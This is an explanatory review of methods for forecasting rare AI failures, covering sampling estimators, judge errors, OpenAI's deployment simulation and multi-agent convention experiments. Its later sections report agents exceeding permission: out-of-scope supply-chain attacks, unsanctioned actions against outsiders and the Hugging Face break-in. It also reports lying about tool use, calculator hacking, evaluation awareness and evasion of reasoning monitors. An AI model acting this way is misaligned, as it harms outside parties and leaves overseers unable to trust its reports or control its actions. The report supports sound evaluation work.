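The estimate is correct on average for any grouping of the answers, but it varies widely between runs when the grouping is poor. In the main test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation of one prompt about once in 80,000 attempts. With random grouping, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activity early in the text and a toxicity score later, was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping by the toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient, probably because the score gives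 little information about a text that has barely begun.

Liu and colleagues also report that their method's average estimate was closer to the true rate than those of two proposal-based methods, including Angell's. But they estimated the true rate from about a million plain samples, only 13 of which were toxic. That estimate has a standard error of 28%, so differences of a few percentage points between methods mean little. The spread of results across 40 runs is more informative. By that measure, Angell's method was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling on this prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues found a 10-fold to 20-fold saving. The test used a different model and a rival team's implementation, but it suggests that the saving doesn't automatically carry over to new settings.

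The team's tests on larger models covered harmful requests with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. At the top of that range, plain sampling with the same 1,024 answers would find about 39 failures, with a standard error of 16% of the failure rate. The weighted ensemble's average estimate was also off by 16%, so it offered no visible benefit for a failure that common.

The weighted ensemble had its clearest advantage when the definition of failure changed. Liu and colleagues set up each method to measure strongly toxic stories, then reused the same samples to estimate the rate of a wider class that included milder ones. The two proposal-based estimates were about 60% too low because the proposals rarely produced the milder stories. The weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A company that expects to revise its safety rules could therefore use this method and keep its old samples.

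In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also let the original model write every token. They wanted to know how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They took a finished story, cut it at a random point and had the model write a new ending. They then chose between the old and new versions at random, with a bias towards harder text. They ran long chains of these edits with biases of different strengths, then combined the results to reconstruct the original distribution.

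They gave this method and plain sampling about 400 million tokens each. Plain sampling produced 4.2 million stories but none in many of the extreme score ranges, while the edited chains covered those ranges and reached probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. When the researchers doubled the length of the chains, some of the most extreme estimates changed by almost their full value, so those are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude. Many of the least readable stories sampled repeated one syllable dozens of times, which a simple filter could catch.

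Yang and colleagues later ran Dorman and colleagues' method on five of their own token events. Its estimate was within 3% of the true probability for a 1 in 1,600 event and 35% too low for a 1 in 87,000 event. It never produced the token for the three rarer events. They used the same settings for every event, so tuning might have helped. But the method moves from one text to the next by small steps, and there may be no intermediate step towards a single rare word.

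### What a developer needs to use them

| Method | Access to the model | How the user specifies the failure | Rarest event checked against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Parameters and output probabilities | A judge and examples of the behaviour | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Parameters and output probabilities | An exact test and a graded training signal | About 1 in a billion |
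| Liu and colleagues | Internal activity for the best results | A graded score that also works on unfinished answers | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Dorman and colleagues | Text only, if the model can continue a partly written answer | A graded score | About 1 in 87,000, in Yang and colleagues' retest |

A company testing its own model has all of this access, but outside evaluators can often see only the text. Those who can see only the text could use Dorman's method, or a weaker version of the weighted ensemble that groups answers by score alone.

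All four methods require someone to name the failure in advance. Where a method also needs a graded score, one may be hard to define, because many serious failures have no obvious halfway stage. For example, an agent either deletes the database or doesn't, so Yang and colleagues suggest training on a necessary step instead, such as issuing a delete command. Each measurement also applies to a single prompt. To estimate the risk across all users, a developer must repeat it over a representative set of prompts or extrapolate from the highest values, and either approach can miss a dangerous kind of prompt.

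### When the judge errs more often than the model

A program can check without error whether a word appears in a text, but detecting harm usually requires a judge, often another language model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. In a million answers, the judge will flag about 101, only one of which is harmful. The measured rate will be about 1 in 9,900, roughly 100 times too high. Sampling more answers reduces the random variation in this estimate but doesn't remove the error caused by the judge.

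Importance sampling gives the same inflated rate on average, but its estimates vary far more from test to test. If 80% of the proposal's answers are ordinary harmless ones, a test of 1,000 answers has about an 8% chance of including a false alarm. The other 92% of tests give roughly the true rate of one in a million. A single false alarm makes the estimate over 1,000 times too high, because its weight is about 1.25, compared with a few millionths for a real failure. The developer can tell from the large weight which answer to read.

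The same arithmetic applies to the finding that models fail at least once on most requests when each is asked 10,000 times. If a judge raised 1 false alarm per 10,000 answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never did anything harmful. Angell and colleagues reported 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Their judge was probably more accurate than this, because their figure of 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B means it raised no more than about 1 false alarm per 50,000 answers, if false alarms were spread evenly across requests. But the false-alarm rate could differ between models, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

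A developer would have to run a judge on about 30 million harmless answers without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10 million. Reading the flagged answers by hand takes much less work, since the judge in the example flags only 101 per million. But this doesn't find harmful answers that the judge misses, and those still make the corrected estimate too low.

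## How close do forecasts made before release come to behaviour in use?

A developer who has measured how often a model fails on one prompt still needs to know how often users will send prompts like it. The best guide is users' conversations with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used such conversations to forecast how new OpenAI models would behave, then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

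### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers, who work at OpenAI, call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
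4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 to compare two mortgages and then asked it to look up the current interest rate. The simulation keeps the conversation through the second request and replaces GPT-5.2's answer to that request with one from GPT-5.4. It stops after that one reply, although real users would react to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

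The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and the coding tool Codex, so their rates cover only part of how people use these models.

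Of the 20 categories of behaviour tracked, eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses behind both the forecast and the observed rates. If it missed half of all lies about tools, both rates would be half the true rate and the forecast would look just as accurate. The comparison therefore tests how well the simulation matches real use, but not how accurate the grader is.

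### More common or less common?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less frequent. Williams and colleagues compared their method with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used in release decisions. The set contains real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.

Over three releases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the tests predicted no change. Simulation got all three right. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

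For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. Developers have less reason to care about these changes, since the rates hardly moved.

### How close the forecast rates were

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so both sets of forecasts were blind to the results, but only the first set was made before release.

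OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across the releases. This error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of 1.5 means the forecast was either 15 or about 6.7 times in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, simulation was little better than a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The naive forecast's median error, calculated from the rates in the study, was also about 1.5. Simulation came within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 categories, and the naive forecast for 13. The table shows six categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

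| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (naive forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of naive forecast | Error of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
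| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 21 |

The team had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the naive forecast of reusing the previous model's rates, under a scoring rule fixed in advance. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which favoured the naive forecast, and simulation made large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Simulation did better where it was most needed, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The naive forecast cannot predict a change, so the 200% rise in lying about tools is a success for simulation.

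The correlation between forecast and observed rates was also high, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. But GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in a test, and with rates this far apart, any method that roughly separated common behaviours from rare ones would get a high correlation.

Simulation also gave better rate forecasts than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This was not a very demanding comparison, because the Challenging Prompts scores were converted into rates by fitting a line through only three earlier models for each category. The blind analysis had favoured simulation in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They corrected it after seeing the results, so they don't treat the final result as confirmation. The forecasts made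 before release had done better in 7 categories (p = 0.13).

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI regards this as a form of reward hacking. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's, or 17 cases per million replies, but the observed rate was triple GPT-5.2's, or about 350 per million.

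Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now. All five forecasts for GPT-5.4 that were off by more than a factor of two were too low. This is also a concern, because underestimates could lead a developer to release a model that misbehaves more than expected.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the automated audit. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period, so the audit's success rests on a single case, and the behaviour in that case was fairly common.

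The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The team concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 replies per 100,000. This conclusion depends on the audit catching every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one past success is weak evidence that it does.

### Unrealistic surroundings and changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example if a search tool behaves differently. It can also be wrong because users of the new model ask for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well as on the older ones from GPT-5.2:

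forecast / observed rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / observed rate)

The two simulated rates differ only in their prefixes, so their ratio measures the effect of changed inputs. Comparing the simulated rate on new prefixes with the observed rate measures how unrealistic the environment is, because both involve the same model and the same kind of conversation. If a poor search tool cut the simulated rate to a third of the observed rate and the old prefixes raised it by half, the errors would partly cancel and the forecast would be half the observed rate.

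The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this. That is encouraging because software is easier to fix than a change in what users want, but the study includes no ChatGPT forecast using the corrected software.

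A change in inputs, which is a form of distribution shift, can alter a model's average failure rate even when the model stays the same. Such shifts happen while a single model is in use. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of one deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers now suspect that a sample of the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts than one from the longer period they used.

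All the forecasts were for successive models in one series. A new tool or a much more capable model could lead people to ask for things that rarely appear in the old conversations. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence about such changes.

### Behaviour too rare for the sample

OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate the method could detect in these experiments was about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a behaviour with exactly that frequency would appear once on average, and not at all 37% of the time.

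Replaying more conversations lowers the minimum failure rate that a simulation can detect, but slowly. A simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling that favours the conversations most likely to produce failures. Another option is to extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities, but Jones and colleagues found large errors when doing this. Neither method would help predict a failure that requires a new tool if no prefix from the old conversations leads the model to use the tool in that way.

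### Does the model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will score well on average but behave worse in use. Adding more test questions won't correct the score if the model recognises them too.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as coming from a test or from real use. Automated monitors searched the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for what the researchers call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

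| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations mistaken for tests were mostly ones in which people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Simulated conversations look real partly because they are designed so that almost everything the model reads in them comes from a real conversation.

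The figures for traditional tests are averages of widely varying rates. The 26.8% figure pools 15 sets of tests for scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own aims. In eight of these sets, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test. Nearly all of the pooled rate comes from one very large set about sabotaging safety research, in which the model mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of transcripts.

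Two of the three measures and the graders for the misalignment categories depend on the model writing down what it is thinking. These methods may work less well for later models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports an OpenAI test in which models were told to alter their chain of thought. For medium-length reasoning, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A good match between simulated and real conversations for GPT-5.2 is therefore weak evidence about these newer models.

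### What outside auditors can do

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with public data to see how well an outside auditor could do. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. These conversations are a dated sample of what users ask, since they took place with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

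Forecasts based on WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. An auditor could therefore learn roughly which problems are common, but would often choose the wrong model in a close comparison.

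Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. All of the models, including those in WildChat, came from OpenAI. Nobody has shown that WildChat works as well for other companies' models.

### Simulating coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat, because the agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the commands' results.

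The test used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents running GPT-5.4. The model imitating the tools had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands in the copied code and return the real output.

To check realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. A stronger judge might still find a difference.

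Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, its rates were roughly within the margin of error of those in real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

### The rate depends on the conditions

Deployment simulation estimates an average over ordinary use. Other tests deliberately create unusual conditions, and their rates can be far higher.

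In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident the same month, involving a cybersecurity challenge it had run 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, across ten of the runs, that targeted real people and organisations outside the challenge. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

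Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included at least one such action, compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The overall rate of 8% is therefore well below Mythos 5's rate and above that of every other model.

Even the 21% is less certain than it would be from 43 independent runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

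The conditions also made such actions more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. According to OpenAI, the agents also had no explicit instructions about which uses of the internet were allowed. The faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the limits even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge properly.

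AISI writes that it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It mentions no numerical forecast, so the incident is not an example of a failed forecast.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for the same kind of behaviour before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment this time, so no action could reach a real target. The filters were off again. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

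Astra's rate fell substantially when AISI stated that anything not on its list was out of scope, according to Financial Express, though Help Net Security notes that some complete attacks still occurred. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The rate might have been different if a human supervisor had answered "no".

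According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could bias the rate in either direction. A model might attack more readily if it believed nothing was real, or less readily if it suspected someone was checking its behaviour.

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how widely one model's rates can vary. The table includes AISI's measurements of cheating, as reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. The table also includes figures for a simulation of employees' coding tasks, taken from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

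| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity evaluations | An attempt to cheat | 12.6% of tests |
| AISI's simulated cyber tests | A completed supply-chain attack out of scope | 6.3% of runs |
| AISI's July challenge, with internet access | An unsanctioned action against outsiders | 1 of 35 runs |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | A higher-severity misalignment flag | 73 flags, in a simulation of about 54,000 tasks |

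The tasks, safeguards and definitions of misbehaviour all differ, so none of these figures can substitute for another. Even the ranking of two models can reverse. In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 higher-severity flags to Sol's 73, and OpenAI describes Astra as the better-aligned model. In AISI's simulated attacks, however, Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's. A company would therefore have reason to prefer Astra for everyday programming and Sol for security tests with the filters off.

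Both results can be right if everyday coding tasks rarely resemble AISI's test. If one task in 100,000 does, and Astra attacks in 29.2% of those and never otherwise, its overall rate would be about 1 in 340,000. That is below the lowest rate that OpenAI's chat simulations could detect. A simulation of ordinary use would probably miss the attacks, even though they were common in the conditions that produce them. With the usual filters on, the overall rate should be lower still.

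A developer therefore also needs tests aimed at particular conditions, and testers have to know which conditions to create. AISI based its test of Astra on what agents had done in earlier incidents. Help Net Security quotes AISI's warning that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown. AISI calls this an open technical question.

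## Do averages over individual agents predict what a group of agents will do?

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Once deployed, agents may read and answer one another's messages, so each agent's behaviour changes the conditions the others face. Even a perfectly accurate average over agents tested alone can therefore give the wrong forecast for the group.

### The mean-field approximation

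Tracking every interaction in a large group is impractical. The mean-field approximation from physics treats each agent as responding to the average state of the whole group instead of to the particular agents it has met.

Suppose agents repeatedly choose between options A and B, and let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. A standard mean-field model is

probability of choosing A = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm + h)]

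where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their bias towards A. The group settles when the choices that agents make in response to m add up to the same m:

m = tanh(βm + h)

With no bias (h = 0), the only solution for β below 1 is an even split. At β = 1.1, the even split is unstable, and the group shifts until about 75% of agents choose the same option. At β = 1.5, about 93% do. An agent that knows nothing about the group chooses A half the time in all three cases, so a test of isolated agents can't distinguish the cases.

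*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fitted this curve to three language models in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. The curve was S-shaped at every group size. As groups grew, the pull of the majority stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. Constants measured in a group of 20 would therefore be approximately right for a group of 500.

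Averages over individual agents predict group behaviour best when the group is large, its members are similar, and any member can interact with any other. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested the last condition with simple rule-based agents. Agents that sampled opinions from the whole group reached consensus at every group size. When the same agents were arranged in a ring and sampled only their neighbours, groups of about 30 or more got stuck in separate blocks with different opinions, so an average of 50% would describe neither block.

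Wu and Xiao also show that an effect can disappear in a larger group even though each agent responds the same way. Their language-model agents decided whether to give money to a partner, and the main model they tested refused after a single report that the partner had kept a donation. In a group of eight with one scripted defector, such reports led to ten refusals. In a group of 64, no report arrived in time to affect any of 945 decisions. Predicting refusals in a group therefore requires knowing both how agents respond to a report on average and what share of decisions a report reaches in time.

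### Chance in small groups

Mean-field equations leave out chance. If N agents choose independently, each picking A with probability p, the share that picks A has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

Fluctuations shrink only as one over the square root of group size, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many agents. Suppose each agent first chooses A with probability 0.5, and the group then settles on A if at least 45% chose it and on B otherwise. The mean-field forecast is always A, because the expected share choosing A is 50%.

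| Group size | Standard deviation of the share choosing A | Chance that the group settles on B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.2 points | 27% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.07% |

The larger groups are this predictable only because the agents choose independently. If a misleading instruction biases them all in the same direction, adding agents doesn't average out the error. Similarly, repeating a test question adds little evidence when the failures share a cause.

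### Granovetter's hundred people

Differences between agents can make a forecast wrong even when no randomness is involved. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to act. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have acted.

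If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody else joins. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, while the number of participants falls from 100 to 1.

A forecaster who modelled everyone as the average person would predict that nobody acts in either group, because nobody would be willing to go first. The full list of thresholds gives the right prediction for both groups. If F(r) is the number of people with a threshold of r or less, participation grows from r to F(r) at each step and stops when F(r) = r. In the original group F(1) is 2, so participation continues to grow past one person, but in the changed group F(1) is 1, so it stops there.

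Thresholds in real groups are not so evenly spaced. If 100 people each drew a threshold at random from 0 to 99, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that nobody drew 0, in which case the action would never start. Two groups drawn from the same population can therefore behave very differently.

The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because its people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group less sensitive to small changes in its thresholds, and so more predictable. In the changed group, one extra participant would restart the chain. If each of the 99 people waiting had a 1% chance of acting spontaneously in any round, the chance that at least one did so would be 63% in the first round alone. Language-model agents usually have some randomness of this kind.

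### Conventions among language-model agents

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran the naming-game experiments in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025). In the main version, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. An agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and its prompt listed its last five interactions. The prompt did not mention a larger group, and agents earned no points for agreement beyond the pair.

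Groups of agents nevertheless settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds with three of them. A round has as many interactions as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter in about as many rounds.

To find out where collective bias comes from, the researchers reduced the choice to the letters Q and M. Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with no preference. After one interaction, averaged over the equally likely histories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, again with no significant bias. By the third interaction the figure was 56.3%. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45.1%. The preference for M appeared only in the agent's response to certain histories, so a test of first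 moves could not detect it.

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama-2-70b. With Llama-3.1-70B, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

The required share also depends on which convention is in place. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues calculated that 3% of a large group of DeepSeek agents could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. The average of the two figures, 33%, would greatly overestimate the first share and underestimate the second. They also found that the required share can vary substantially from run to run in small groups and stabilises only above a certain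 group size.

### How large is large enough?

Three of the four researchers behind *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) had also run the original experiments. They used a more detailed mean-field model, which groups agents by what they remember. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. The researchers measured how likely a single agent was to choose each word in every state, then calculated how a large group would change:

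rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The sum runs over all pairs of states.

Simulated groups matched this equation once they were large enough. Beyond a critical size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word (the "strong word"). The critical size was as low as two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and around 10,000 for another. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% over four increasing group sizes. A developer who ran a few small groups could easily have seen both outcomes and concluded that large groups could also settle on either word.

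Small groups can even be misleading about which option larger groups will favour. For one word pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other. Individual agents from the four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet groups converged on "her" for two models and on "his" for the other two.

These results show that tests of single agents can predict how a large group will behave, provided the tests cover every situation the group will create. That is feasible with two words. With ten words and the same memory, there would be about 10 billion states to test, and with free conversation the possible situations cannot all be listed.

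Larger groups don't always agree more reliably, either. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which agents agreed on an arbitrary choice only below a critical group size that depended on the model. Flint and colleagues point out that those agents could see the state of the whole group, while agents in the naming game learn only from their partners. So a critical size found under one set of rules may not hold under another.

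### Criticism and replication

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training text may have described the naming game, and that the models may be reproducing its known result. They also consider it trivial that agents repeat a word that the game has rewarded. The original researchers reply that this rule is a standard part of the game, and that it doesn't explain why groups favour some words or why small minorities can overturn a convention. Their reply is stronger on why groups favour some words, since published accounts of the game are unlikely to teach a model to prefer M to Q. It is weaker on tipping points, which are a well-known result that could have been in the training text.

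In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) independently ran the game with 24 agents and ten names on 12 open models, and conventions formed in ten of them. He then tested committed minorities of 10% to 40% in nine of those ten. The smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of runs was 20% for two models and 30% or 40% for five, while in the other two no share he tried was enough. The corresponding range in human experiments is 21% to 25%. Tipping points therefore replicated in most of the models tested, but the critical share varied between models.

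Bin Tareaf also found that conventions formed largely because the agents already tended to favour the same names. When he gave each agent the names in a different order, agents running seven of the eight models still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The original experiments had shuffled the names, so list order can't explain their results. When agents share a strong preference, a test of isolated agents may predict the group's choice quite well.

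Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. Presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence cut the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Bin Tareaf's study is a single-author preprint. It tested models of modest size, so larger models may be less sensitive to such changes.

### Groups that mix different models

Companies often combine a strong model with cheaper ones, which breaks the assumption that agents are similar. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put eight agents from each of three models in one group and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model. If every agent had equal influence, each label would win a third of the time. In all seven model families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups split evenly between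 a larger and a smaller model, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time.

The researchers adapted the mean-field equation by giving each model a weight w for how strongly its label pulls on the group:

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × (wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²)

Here xₖ is label k's average share of the agents' choices. For three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, the fitted weights were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from the largest model to the smallest. When the shares start equal, the equation predicts that the largest model's label will always win. It won in 78% of trials, and a different label won in the rest because chance has a large effect with only 24 agents.

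The weights came from the same runs they describe, so they explain the results more than they predict them. Minegishi and colleagues leave open whether a model's weight can be measured before it joins a group. Size also doesn't help predict which model will win when the models are about equally large. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which the researchers considered too even to call any model dominant.

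### Participation in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a rare case in which a large group of agents was observed outside an experiment on group behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

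About 58% of the agents that used the board took part, but they were at most 3.5% of all agents if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Neither figure is the probability that a given agent would join, because the agents faced different circumstances. The search for ways to cheat usually began with agents that had been given impossible tasks by mistake. More agents reached the board as OpenAI launched new batches. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part, so most of the roughly 500 users that did not take part were probably not active on it at that point.

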